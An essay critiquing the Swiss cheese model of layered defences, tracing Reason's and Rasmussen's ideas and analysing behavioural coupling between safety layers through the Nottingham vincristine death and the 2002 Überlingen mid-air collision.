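# When safety layers adapt to one another: a critique of the Swiss cheese model

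## The Swiss cheese model and the arithmetic of layers

The Swiss cheese model depicts how accidents happen in systems with several safeguards. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, each weakness in it is a hole, and harm follows when a hazard passes through a hole in every slice. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, gave the model its best-known form in 2000. Safety specialists in medicine, aviation and other high-risk industries use it widely, and some writers on AI safety use it too. It illustrates defence in depth, the older engineering practice of using several layers so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. A layer is any barrier, check, safeguard or person meant to stop a hazard from causing harm.

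Many readers of the Swiss cheese model multiply the failure rates of its layers. If one layer lets through a tenth of the dangerous cases and a second lets through a fifth, they expect the two together to let through a fiftieth. This assumes that the layers fail independently. Critics point out that many layers are people, who know what other protection is in place and may work differently because of it.

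### Reason's picture

The model became famous through *Human error* (2000), a three-page article Reason wrote for doctors in the *BMJ*. Its drawing is simpler than the accident models Reason had published during the 1990s, as Larouzee and Le Coze recount in *Good and bad reasons* (2020). In the article, Reason criticised the habit of blaming an accident on the nurse, surgeon or pilot nearest to it. He argued that people make errors even in the best organisations, so the useful question is how and why the defences failed.

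Some slices are engineered, such as alarms, physical barriers and automatic shutdowns. Others are people, such as anaesthetists and control room operators, and others are procedures. Every slice has holes, which constantly open, close and move. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because another slice stops the hazard. Harm occurs when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard reach a victim.

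The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machinery, such as slips, lapses, mistakes and breaches of procedure. They take effect at once and usually do not last. Reason's example is Chernobyl, where the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that design, management or maintenance created earlier, and they can go unnoticed for years until something exposes them. Understaffing in a hospital pushes nurses into errors, for example, and an alarm that nobody can trust leaves a lasting hole in the defences. Because latent conditions already exist, people who look for them can find and repair them before an accident.

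The article gives no probabilities and does not state that layers fail independently of one another. Parts of it suggest that failures in different layers can be linked. At Chernobyl, a single crew opened holes in several slices. Understaffing can weaken every check that the same tired people carry out. Reason also remarked that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people.

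Others added the idea of chance. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, described the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm following when they all line up. Perneger also surveyed 85 people who said they knew the model well, most of them from health care quality management, and found that they disagreed about it. Only 48% read the arrow in the drawing as the path from hazard to patient harm, and only 32% thought that adding a slice was a way to make health care safer. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's glossary entry *Swiss Cheese Model* cautions that the drawing may suggest the slices are independent when they may not be.

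### Why people multiply

A layer's miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that it fails to stop. For two layers, A and B, the share that gets past both follows from a rule of probability that has no exceptions:

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails given that A failed)

The last term is B's conditional miss rate, which is its miss rate on the dangerous cases that the other layers let through. Layers are independent when one layer's failure does not change the chance that another fails. In that case, B's conditional miss rate equals its ordinary miss rate, and anyone who has tested the two layers separately can multiply their miss rates.

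Engineers have good reason to want this shortcut. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation regulation, gives the standard calculation: if each of two parts has a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period, the chance that both fail is 0.0001 squared, or 0.00000001, which is ten thousand times smaller. Direct testing cannot establish figures like that. The US aviation regulator asks that a safety-critical element fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, or about 114,000 years. By multiplying, engineers can reach numbers of that order on paper from test results that a laboratory can produce.

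Designers of nuclear plants have to build independence into their safety layers. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists independence as a requirement of defence in depth in nuclear power, so that one cause does not defeat several layers, and gives the example of a plant operator using safety equipment from different manufacturers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of evidence on general-purpose AI, similarly suggested "independent and overlapping" layers, so that if one fails the others will still be effective, and gave the Swiss cheese model as another name for this approach. The report's second key update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), prints a Swiss cheese diagram with the weaker claim that if one layer fails, the others *may* still succeed.

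The earlier report used infection control as its example, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each work imperfectly but work well together. They act by different mechanisms, but the same person decides whether to use each one, and someone who has been vaccinated may not wear a mask.

For an AI system, one of the layers is often a monitor, which automatically checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions for signs of harm. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through the multiplication for four layers around a generative model and then discuss where it fails. The resulting figure could easily end up in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers of aviation technology, medical devices and defence software already have to produce safety cases.

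Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) wrote that independence rarely holds among spare components in engineered systems. They added that a spare generally does lower the chance of failure, so they were disputing the size of the benefit.

### Common causes, blind spots and coupling

A common-cause failure occurs when one outside cause, such as a flood or a budget cut, makes several layers fail. Two mains-powered alarm clocks, for example, will both fail in a power cut. In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean, which the industry had thought nearly impossible. Volcanic ash had clogged them all, and they restarted only after the aircraft had descended below the cloud. The outside cause can also be a person. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which the same staff had checked all three engines and refitted the oil lines of each without the seals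 that prevent leaks. AHRQ gives the example of three checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient, all of which can fail when staff rush in an emergency.

A shared blind spot is a case that several layers miss because people built or trained them alike. Two proofreaders who learned the same wrong spelling at school will both let it pass. In a classic software experiment, Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to one specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. In experiments that Downer cites, deliberately different designs were safer than identical copies, though less safe than truly independent parts would have been. Designers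 who assume the same normal conditions also leave out the same abnormal ones. A 20-pound swan will strain any engine built to swallow birds of less than 4 pounds.

Behavioural coupling occurs when one layer performs differently because another layer exists or because people believe the other layer works. A driver whose new car beeps when something is close behind may stop turning round to look. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites can backfire. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes two of Sagan's mechanisms. One is shirking, where each person is likely to check something less thoroughly when more people are checking it. The other is overcompensation, where people with more protection take more risks, for example by running a machine past its first limit because they expect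 a second detector to catch any problem.

Norman guessed that shirking helped a fault get past more than 100 reviewers of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but the 747 over the Indian Ocean is a firmer example. The industry was so sure that four engines could not fail together that it taught pilots to treat the signs of such a failure as an instrument fault. This trust in the engines had weakened the crew as a safety layer before any engine stopped.

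Of these three problems, only behavioural coupling involves one layer responding to another. The power cut would stop either clock even if it were the only one, and each proofreader would let the misspelling through even when working alone. Coupling can also start without a failure. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) sorts related failures into those that cascade from one part to another and those that share an external cause. The driver who stops looking round fits neither group well, because the beeper may be working perfectly.

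Safety layers can respond to one another in ways that help as well as harm. Bunn (2004), replying to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards should not be treated as independent backups, but pointed out that adding guards can improve each one's performance. Guards at some US nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might give each of them a reason to stay and fight. It would also provide enough people to require that nobody does a critical job alone. Reason's article likewise counts people's adjustments to changing events among a system's most important safeguards.

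### A checker and a filter

Suppose 1,000 dangerous cases arrive and a human checker, working alone, misses 100 of them, or 10%. The organisation then puts an automatic filter in front of the checker. The filter misses 20%, so 200 dangerous cases reach the checker. If the checker still misses 10% of those, 20 cases get past both layers. That is 2% of the original 1,000, as expected if the layers fail independently.

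If the checker relaxes because the filter is there, and misses 30% of what the filter lets through, 60 cases get past, or 6%. This is still better than having no filter, but it is three times the predicted figure. If the checker misses 50%, 100 cases get past, as many as without the filter. Above 50%, the pair is worse than the checker alone. At 60%, for example, 120 cases get past. But a checker who has less to read might read it more carefully, and at a miss rate of 5% only 10 cases would get past, fewer than predicted.

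In general, let *c* be the checker's miss rate when working alone, *f* the filter's miss rate, and *c′* the checker's miss rate on what the filter lets through. The pair lets through *f* × *c′*, so the filter helps as long as

*c′* < *c* / *f*

and the pair breaks even when the two sides are equal. For a checker who misses 10% alone, the condition gives these limits:

| Filter's miss rate | Total if independent | Checker's break-even miss rate |
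|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.5% | out of reach |

The more dangerous cases a filter misses, the less the checker has to relax to cancel the filter's benefit. If the filter misses half of them, the benefit is gone once the checker's miss rate doubles. If the filter misses no more than the checker would alone, adding it cannot make matters worse, even if the checker stops looking altogether. The risky arrangement is therefore a mediocre filter in front of a good checker.

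A conditional miss rate of 30% can occur even if nobody has relaxed. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 cases are easy and 200 are hard, and that the filter stops every easy case and misses every hard one. Working alone, the checker misses 5% of the easy cases (40) and 30% of the hard ones (60), which is the same 10% overall as before. With the filter in front, the checker sees only the hard cases and misses 60 of them. The total miss rate is again 6%, but here it is entirely because both layers have trouble with the same cases.

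The two explanations can be told apart when the filter and checker together do worse than the checker alone. If the checker performs the same with or without the filter, it would have missed every case that gets past both, so the pair cannot do worse than the checker alone unless the filter creates new hazards of its own. When a pair does do worse, the checker has probably changed. Multiplication then gives the wrong answer because the checker's 10% figure is out of date. This would happen even if the relaxed checker were equally careless about every case, so that the two layers' failures were statistically independent once the filter was in place.

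With more than two layers, total protection depends heavily on how strongly each layer responds to the others. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. Bunn changed one assumption, multiplying every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 with each addition. Protection then rose well above Sagan's peak and declined slowly as more guards were added. In another of Bunn's versions, a lone guard is only 10% effective, but each guard becomes more effective as others join, and nine together provide close to 100% protection.

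All of these curves use assumed numbers, and Bunn knew of no public data on how strong the effects really are. He proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that US nuclear facilities already staged with a more realistic version of laser-tag weapons. But guards are least likely to shirk when they know a test is under way, as they do in these mock attacks.

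## How Reason qualified his own model

Reason had misgivings about layered defences as early as 1990, when he published the first version of his model. Between 1990 and 2008 he wrote that such defences hide faults, that a poor safety culture can weaken all of them together, and that they sometimes cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. In a few passages he also described people who checked less, or feared less, because other safeguards were in place. But he never built this response into the model, and he did not say how it would affect the odds of an accident.

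### From planes to slices

The model began on a paper napkin in a pub one evening in 1987. Reason was struggling with a book on human error, and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, was staying with him. By Reason's account, which Larouzee and Le Coze reproduce, Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes and Reason added the holes.

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, explained where the holes came from. He compared an organisation's hidden weaknesses to "resident pathogens", which a body can carry without falling ill until they combine with stress or another trigger. The more of them a system carries, the more likely some are to meet a trigger. He cited the US nuclear industry's own institute, which had found 387 root causes behind 180 significant events. Plant operators had initiated only about 8% of these. Most of the rest stemmed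 from maintenance or managers' decisions.

The five planes stood for senior decision makers, line management, the preconditions of work (such as reliable equipment and trained staff), the work itself, and defences. Only the defences were safety layers. The other four were parts of any business that produces something, and problems passed down through them. A bad decision at the top could lead to poor training in one department, then to an unsafe act on the shop floor that tested whatever defences remained. In this version, one hole helped to make the next, so failures in different planes were not independent events.

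Reason redrew the model several times over the following decade:

| Year | What he drew | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Five planes, from senior managers to defences | Bad decisions turn into unsafe acts as they pass down the organisation |
| 1993 | A flat chart with a second path | Managers' decisions can weaken defences directly, so an accident no longer needs an unsafe act |
| 1995 | A vertical chart with one path for human error and one for failed barriers | Two-way arrows show feedback between parts of the organisation |
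| 1997 | Hazards, defences and losses, with the causes of weak defences set out by how remote they are | "Latent failures" become "latent conditions", since a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake |
| 1998 | Slices of cheese between hazards and losses | Every slice is a defence, and labels distinguish holes left by active failures from those left by latent conditions |
| 2000 | A simpler drawing of the cheese | The labels for the two kinds of hole are gone |

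The 1995 chart came closest to showing parts of a system that affect one another. Reason soon dropped it, and Larouzee and Le Coze know of no later work that used it. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, had suggested the comparison with cheese in the early 1990s. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, used it to illustrate defences in depth, and in 2000 he drew a simpler version for doctors. Both drawings left out the chain of causes that ran from one plane to the next in the 1990 model. Reason still wrote about latent conditions in the article for doctors, but its drawing shows separate slices connected only by the path of the hazard. The engineer Nancy Leveson later criticised the model for assuming independent barriers, a criticism that fits this drawing much better than the 1990 text.

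Reason's account of how the holes move also changed. In 1990 he wrote of a "trajectory of opportunity" through several defences, which often needed bad luck, such as the unusual cold on the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch. By 1998 he described the holes as in "continuous flux", opening and shutting "according to local circumstances", which might include fatigue, a missing tool or a new supervisor. He did not list the condition of the other slices among these circumstances.

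His last book on the subject, *Organizational Accidents Revisited* (2016), kept the basic account, in which weaknesses in successive defences line up and let a hazard through.

### Rasmussen on hidden decay

Much of Reason's unease about defence in depth came from Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, a paper from the late 1980s, put part of his argument under the heading "The Fallacy of the Defence in Depth Philosophy". Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, widened it from single plants to whole industries. Put together, the argument has six steps:

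1. A system with redundant defences does no harm until several of them fail at once. If someone disables one defence or skips one check, nothing visible happens.
2. People are very reliable when they can see their mistakes and correct them. Rasmussen's example was driving through Paris in the rush hour. Staff who leave a defence out of action get no such signal, so it stays out of action.
3. The longer such faults last, the likelier it is that enough of them will overlap to let an accident through.
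4. Meanwhile workers look for easier ways to do the job and managers for cheaper ones. They can see what they save, but they cannot see the safety margin shrinking, so their work drifts towards the limit of what is safe.
5. The position of that limit depends on other people. A shortcut may be harmless while every other defence is sound and deadly once colleagues elsewhere have taken shortcuts of their own.
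6. In the end some quite ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour releases the accident. If an extra safety measure had blocked that trigger, another would probably have done the same later.

A small calculation shows how much the third step matters. Suppose that staff accidentally disable each of three defences about once a year, at unrelated times. If they notice within a day, each defence is out for 1 day in 365, and all three are out together for about 1 day in 49 million. If they take a month to notice, each is out for a twelfth of the time, and all three are out together for about 1 day in 1,700, or five hours a year. The overlap is about 28,000 times as common, even though the staff make no more mistakes and the mistakes are still independent.

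In this calculation, halving the time to notice a mistake helps exactly as much as halving the number of mistakes. Rasmussen expected more from noticing mistakes sooner. People become skilled by trying variations, and companies survive by changing how they work, so he thought nobody could or should stop them.

The fifth step is easiest to see in the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open. Rasmussen traced the accident back to decisions about the ship's design, harbours, cargo, passengers, timetable and crew. Equipment, trucks and passengers had all added to its load, and the company had transferred it to the Zeebrugge route while pressing the crew for time. Reason added in his 1990 paper that a very high tide and unsuitable docking facilities had left the ship low at the bow, which made open doors more dangerous. The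 crew who failed to close them had not designed the berth or set the timetable. People in each department were trying to keep costs down, and none of them could easily see the combined result.

Rasmussen concluded from the court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl that the organisations had moved steadily towards an accident under pressure to cut costs, and that the accidents were not a coincidence of independent failures. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because all four cases are disasters. A company whose defences decayed in the same way without an accident would not have ended up in court, so the cases cannot show how fast defences usually decay or how often the decay ends in disaster.

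Some of this decay has a common cause, since every department faces the same commercial pressure. But the second step describes an unusual kind of behavioural coupling. A disabled defence stays disabled because the remaining defences keep its loss from showing. This can happen even if nobody trusts those other defences or knows they exist. An operator makes a mistake, another layer absorbs the consequences, and the operator never learns of the mistake. Urging people to stay vigilant would do little about this, because they would still not know that anything had gone wrong.

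Rasmussen also reported studies of anti-lock car brakes and separate bicycle paths in which road users adapted their behaviour in ways that offset the intended gain in safety. The psychologist Gerald Wilde explained such results by "risk homeostasis", the idea that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive steady. Rasmussen thought people responded instead to how close they felt to losing control. On his account, a safety device can leave drivers worse off if they use up the extra margin it gives them and the device also makes the loss of control at the limit more sudden.

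He proposed making the limit visible. People should be able to see how much margin remained, practise near the limit, and hear when somebody had broken a condition on which safety depended. He still wanted hazardous plants to keep their layers. For a reactor meltdown, where learning from repeated accidents is unacceptable, he accepted risk calculations based on several functionally independent protective systems. But he thought that staff should monitor the assumptions behind such a calculation throughout the life of the plant, and he complained that companies generally used the calculation only to get a design accepted. He also saw why a separate safety department would struggle to do this work. When it succeeds, it has nothing visible to show, so it is among the first things cut when money is short.

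### Culture and the loss of fear

By 1998 Reason had taken up Rasmussen's point. In *Achieving a safe culture* he called defences in depth "a mixed blessing" because they make a bad accident much less likely but also make the system more opaque to the people who run it. He had written much the same in 1990, when he described this opacity as the penalty for elaborate protection.

The newer part of the paper concerned fear. The controllers of a well-defended plant work at a distance from the process and often from its dangers, and bad events are so rare that little reminds them of what could happen. Miners and construction workers may have poor tools and brutal conditions, but they can see what might kill them, so their vigilance seldom lapses for long. Reason therefore thought that a nuclear plant or an airline was more exposed to a poor safety culture than a mine.

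He used "culture" to mean the values and beliefs that people in an organisation share, and the work habits that go with them. He argued that only culture is widespread enough to weaken every slice, because a large organisation's defences are spread across many departments. Where people do not appreciate the dangers, they make more errors and break more rules. They also create longer-lasting holes, for instance by buying inadequate equipment or neglecting emergency training. Worst of all, in Reason's view, they fail to fix the holes they already know about. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were missing from the Singapore office's accounts. The group treasurer later admitted that there was no excuse for not treating this as urgent, but said that "there was always something else more pressing."

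Another of his examples was the Royal Navy between the early 1860s and the late 1880s. Britain was not at war with a major power, steam had left crews with fewer sails and ropes to tend, and captains won promotion by having the shiniest ships. Sailors took the armoured watertight doors off their hinges and filed and rubbed them until they gleamed and no longer kept water out. This single layer decayed because the navy rewarded shine and peacetime gave people little reason to test the seals, not because anyone trusted another layer.

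A shared culture and a response between layers affect the multiplication of miss rates differently. Suppose culture is the only link between two layers. Each layer misses 5% of dangerous cases in companies with a good culture and 25% in companies with a poor one, and half of all companies are of each kind. The average miss rate is 15%, so an industry regulator who multiplies the averages will expect 2.25% of cases to get past both layers. The true figure is 3.25%, because both layers are weak in the same companies. A single company can still test its two layers separately and multiply the results to get the right answer, since both tests already reflect its culture. But if one layer relaxes because of the other, separate tests will mislead even that company.

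Reason overstated his case when he wrote that, in a well-defended system, only cultural influences are widespread enough to substantially raise the chance of holes lining up. A flood can also do this, and the holes in two neighbouring layers can line up without any organisation-wide influence if one layer is weakened because the other is strong.

Yet the 1998 paper contains most of what an account of behavioural coupling would need. Reason stated that good defences make accidents rare, that rare accidents make people less afraid, and that people who are less afraid leave more holes in every defence. He used this to argue that an organisation with few accidents has to stay wary by collecting and studying its near misses and regularly checking its own condition. He did not estimate how much protection is lost when people become less afraid, and he plainly thought that defences reduced the risk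 overall. Comparing miners with control room staff could not have given him such an estimate, since the two groups differ in so many other ways.

### Defences that do harm

Some defences cause trouble more directly. Reason noted in 1998 that the experiment that set off the Chernobyl disaster was an attempt to improve the reactor's safety. His 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, already had a chapter on "Dangerous Defences", including layers that conceal faults, procedures that managers keep adding in response to past accidents, and automation. On automation, Reason followed the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who had pointed out that operators must take over when an automatic system cannot cope, but that its usual success gives them little practice, which weakens the human layer.

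In 2000, the year of his article for doctors, Reason also published *Safety paradoxes and safety culture*, which set out four paradoxes. One is that measures meant to make a system safer "can also bring about its destruction" (quoted in the blog post *A Critique of Pure Reason*). Another concerns the common practice of judging an organisation's safety by the number and severity of its accidents, a metric Reason called flawed. Rasmussen's argument gives one reason to agree with him, since a company with redundant defences can have a spotless record while most of those defences are out of action.

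*Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of Reason's book *The Human Contribution* (2008), returns to another paradox. Managers tend to see variation in human behaviour as a source of error, and they try to reduce it with standard procedures, automation and defences in depth. Reason already counted people's adjustments among the most important safeguards, and he replied that managers undermine these adjustments by restricting people to actions that somebody judged safe in advance. Here some layers do weaken another, but they do it by limiting what people can do, even if those people are as alert as ever.

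### Relying on the other safeguards

The 2008 chapter also describes a case in which one layer may have weakened because of the others. In January 2001, an 18-year-old man who had largely recovered from leukaemia came to the Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham for chemotherapy. One of his drugs, vincristine, should be injected into a vein and usually causes irreversible nerve damage if it enters the spine. The hospital had many safeguards against that mistake, but a junior doctor injected the drug into the patient's spine, supervised by a registrar who had been in the post for three days. The patient died just over three weeks later.

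Several safeguards had already failed by then. The hospital's rules required staff to send the vincristine and the spinal drug in separate packages, for use on separate days. Someone had put both in one package to be helpful, because the patient often missed appointments. The registrar handed over the syringes and read out the patient's name, the drug and the dose, but not the route of injection. When the junior doctor asked whether the vincristine should go into the spine, the registrar did not see why the question mattered.

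Reason suggested that the registrar might reasonably have assumed that so many different safeguards could not all have failed. Any drug that reached the bedside for a spinal injection must then have been meant for the spine, and there was no need to mention the route. Reason compared mentioning it to handing someone a plate of soup and telling them to use a spoon. He also wrote that each of the two doctors overestimated what the other knew. So the last two people who could have stopped the injection may each have relied on the other, and the registrar may also have relied on everyone earlier in the process.

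This account fits the definition of behavioural coupling closely, but it is a reconstruction, and Reason worded it as one. The registrar was new, had no senior colleague nearby and was doing a job outside his duties. He might have left out the route even on a ward where he trusted nobody, so a single case can't show whether the cause was misplaced trust or inexperience.

Senior managers can rely on other layers too. In his 1990 paper, Reason described how executives respond to bad news about safety. They may blame careless or incompetent operators, and they often support their position by listing all the safety devices and safe practices already in place. He found this understandable, but it kept them from finding measures that would have helped. Executives are themselves a safeguard because they have the power to repair the others, and a long list of existing protections gave them a reason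 not to look for further measures.

Front-line staff who are good at solving problems can weaken that same safeguard. The 2008 chapter reports a study by Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, who watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals deal with problems such as missing supplies and broken equipment. On 93% of occasions the nurses found a quick local fix and went on caring for their patients. On 42% they asked another nurse for help instead of someone senior enough to deal with the cause. Patients got their care, but managers did not hear about the faults, which stayed hidden like the decay masked by the spare pump in Rasmussen's example. Some of the fixes also bypassed other safeguards.

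Reason proposed teaching junior staff to recognise risky situations at the bedside. They would rate three things from 1 to 3: their own condition, the setting and the task. They should treat a total of six or more as a warning. Fatigue or inexperience raises the first rating, interruptions or missing equipment the second, and a step that people easily forget the third. The method might well have worked in Nottingham, where the registrar was inexperienced and unsupervised and the patient had arrived unannounced. Reason also tells staff to check what their colleagues know and to beware of false assumptions. But none of his examples raises the score when a doctor is counting on safeguards elsewhere in the hospital. A rested, experienced doctor doing a familiar task on a quiet ward would score low even if they were relying on the pharmacy to have caught any mistake.

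## The Überlingen collision and the review it prompted

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. Cockpit recorders captured one crew receiving opposite orders from two safety layers and choosing between them. In the Nottingham case, eighteen months earlier, Reason had to guess what the registrar was thinking.

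*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU), describes the collision. Much of the report concerns safety layers that were missing or switched off. But the last two layers, an air traffic controller and an automatic system on board each aircraft, both acted while there was still time. Either would probably have prevented the collision if the other had done nothing.

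### One controller for several jobs

A Swiss company controlled that part of German airspace from Zurich. Two controllers were on duty that night, with two assistants who were not qualified to direct traffic. About 20 minutes before the collision, one controller went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance and did not expect to return until morning. Managers had known about this practice for years. It began when the night shift had three controllers, so that two could work while the third rested. Staff shortages later cut the shift to two, but controllers kept taking the long break.

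The remaining controller was now both the planner, who looks ahead for aircraft on conflicting paths, and the executive, who gives pilots their instructions. He also had some of the supervisor's duties. Then he took on guiding a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen, a nearby airport. He had to roll his chair between two workstations that used different radio frequencies and showed the same airspace at different scales.

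The planner was meant to be a separate layer who could warn the executive of a conflict. With one person doing both jobs, a single lapse of attention could defeat both layers. This common-cause failure occurred about five minutes before the collision. The Tupolev's crew reported that they were at 36,000 feet, a height the Boeing had reached 21 seconds earlier, and the two aircraft were on course to cross at right angles. They were still 64 nautical miles apart, and a routine instruction would have separated them, but the controller did not notice the conflict.

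The same controller had let two aircraft come too close in May 2001, also while working alone. The BFU saw no reason in either event to doubt his general competence. After the 2001 incident, the company had added a distance scale to the radar screens to help controllers judge separation, but it was unavailable on the night of the collision.

The company had written rules for working alone, but they applied only in the daytime. A supervisor had to watch how busy the controller was, and help had to be close by. When the BFU compared the night of the accident with these rules, it counted the loss of an automatic conflict alert among the shortcomings. In effect, the daytime rules let the company use fewer people as long as the equipment was working. Managers can control this form of behavioural coupling, provided someone brings a second person back when the equipment is unavailable, but nobody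 had that task at night.

### What the technicians switched off

Technicians were changing how the centre's computers divided up the upper airspace. About 22 minutes before the collision, they began switching the radar to a fallback mode. Controllers could still see aircraft, but the system no longer matched new radar targets to flight plans or showed a visual warning when two aircraft were getting too close. Ten minutes later, the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres also went out of service. This was another common-cause failure, since a single maintenance job had weakened several layers.

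The backup telephone system developed a fault of its own. The controller tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, which kept his attention off the other two aircraft. The fault seems to have been bad luck, since the BFU did not trace it to the maintenance work. It was so harmful because the main system was off at the same time.

The BFU's timings show how close several of the layers came to working:

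| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 150 | The visual alert would have appeared in Zurich if it had been on |
| 128 | An alert warns controllers in Karlsruhe, who start telephoning Zurich 12 seconds later |
| 103 | Last moment for an ordinary descent to keep the required separation |
| 50 | The on-board systems warn both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
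| 36 | The on-board systems advise the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | An audible alert sounds once in Zurich, and nobody hears it |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, and the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | The Tupolev's system advises a steeper climb |

The visual alert would have given the controller about 45 seconds to act before it was too late for an ordinary descent. The aircraft were approaching each other at about 710 knots, so the audible alert came too late to help much, even if someone had heard it.

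Controllers in Karlsruhe, in south-west Germany, saw the danger and tried eleven times to call Zurich. They first got an engaged tone and later a ringing tone. The main lines were working again 55 seconds before the collision, but the Zurich controller left the last calls unanswered. Nobody had told him the lines were back, and the BFU thought it very probable that he ignored the ringing for this reason. He was also busy on the radio.

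Karlsruhe's controllers could also have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency. The rules required them to consult the controller responsible for the aircraft first, but they could not reach him, so this safeguard depended on another that had already failed. The BFU still thought they were right not to broadcast, because nobody knew whether either crew was listening on that frequency and a third voice would have added to the confusion.

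### Relying on an alert that was off

Some of the failures in the control room came from people leaving tasks to one another. Before going home, the supervisor told both controllers about the maintenance but did not explain how it would affect their work, because he considered that the system manager's responsibility. The system manager did not explain it either. Two more specialists were in the room during the maintenance, and either might have helped the controller. But he did not know why they were there, and they assumed they were not responsible because the maintenance had been planned long in advance. This resembles the shirking that Sagan feared among guards.

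There was also a written notice about the work, which neither controller had read. Reading it would have helped them little, because it stated that they would be working in fallback mode but not that this meant losing the visual alert.

The controller did not know that the alert was off, and nothing on his screen showed it. The BFU held that controllers should handle traffic the same way whether or not the alert is available, but conceded that one who knew it was missing might plan more conservatively. If so, the controller may have been only as cautious as he would have been with a working alert.

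The checker and filter from the first section show why this combination is so bad. Suppose the checker misses 10% of dangerous cases when working alone but 30% when trusting the filter. If somebody switches the filter off without telling the checker, and the checker stays equally relaxed about every case, 300 of 1,000 dangerous cases get through. Only 100 would have got through if the organisation had never bought a filter. A trusted layer that fails silently can therefore leave a system less safe than if the layer had never existed.

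It is less clear that this happened in Zurich. The controller had a broken telephone and a second screen to watch while handling an approach that, according to the centre's manual, required his undivided attention. Overload alone could explain why he missed the conflict, and the BFU could not compare that night with one when he knew the alert was off.

Participants at a 2004 workshop on the accident suggested that controllers may have come to use the alert to find conflicts, when its purpose was to catch the ones they had missed. If so, their own skill at predicting conflicts may have faded. This kind of coupling would develop more slowly than misplaced trust and be harder to correct. A controller who learns that the alert is off can become more careful immediately, but cannot recover a lost skill during a shift.

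The suggestion also bears on the BFU's judgment that the radar in fallback mode was good enough for safe operation. The bureau reasoned that air traffic control has to work even where no alert exists. The equipment may well have been good enough, but safe operation also depended on how well controllers could find conflicts unaided, and Zurich's controllers did not regularly train in fallback mode. Testing the workshop's idea would have meant comparing how early controllers spotted conflicts with and without the alert, preferably before and after they had got used to having it. The BFU's investigation included no such test, so the loss of skill remains a plausible guess.

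### Climb or descend

The last layer was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, on board each aircraft, which tracks other aircraft by their radio transponders. When two aircraft are about to collide, their TCAS units coordinate and advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower that night, so its TCAS advised the crew to descend.

TCAS works without any equipment on the ground, so neither the maintenance in Zurich nor the broken telephone could affect it. It was independent of the controller in an engineer's sense. But it could only advise the pilots, who had to carry out the manoeuvre themselves, and the Tupolev's pilots were also listening to the controller.

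The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for about a minute and a half, trying to work out its position and altitude. The controller's instruction to descend seemed to resolve the uncertainty, and they started down at once. Just as he finished speaking, TCAS issued a climb command. A copilot who had no assigned duties on the flight pointed out, "It says 'climb'." The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller then repeated his instruction, which ended the discussion. The Boeing's crew, who had no contrary instruction, followed their TCAS command and descended too.

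According to the BFU, the controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the TCAS advice would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed it. The BFU assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed the advice if the controller had not spoken first.

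Two different things had gone wrong between the layers. The Tupolev's crew disregarded TCAS because another layer seemed to be dealing with the danger, which is behavioural coupling. The controller's instruction to the Tupolev to descend would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but TCAS had told the Boeing to descend too. The Boeing's crew cancelled the controller's solution by doing what they were supposed to do, not by relaxing or trusting anyone too much.

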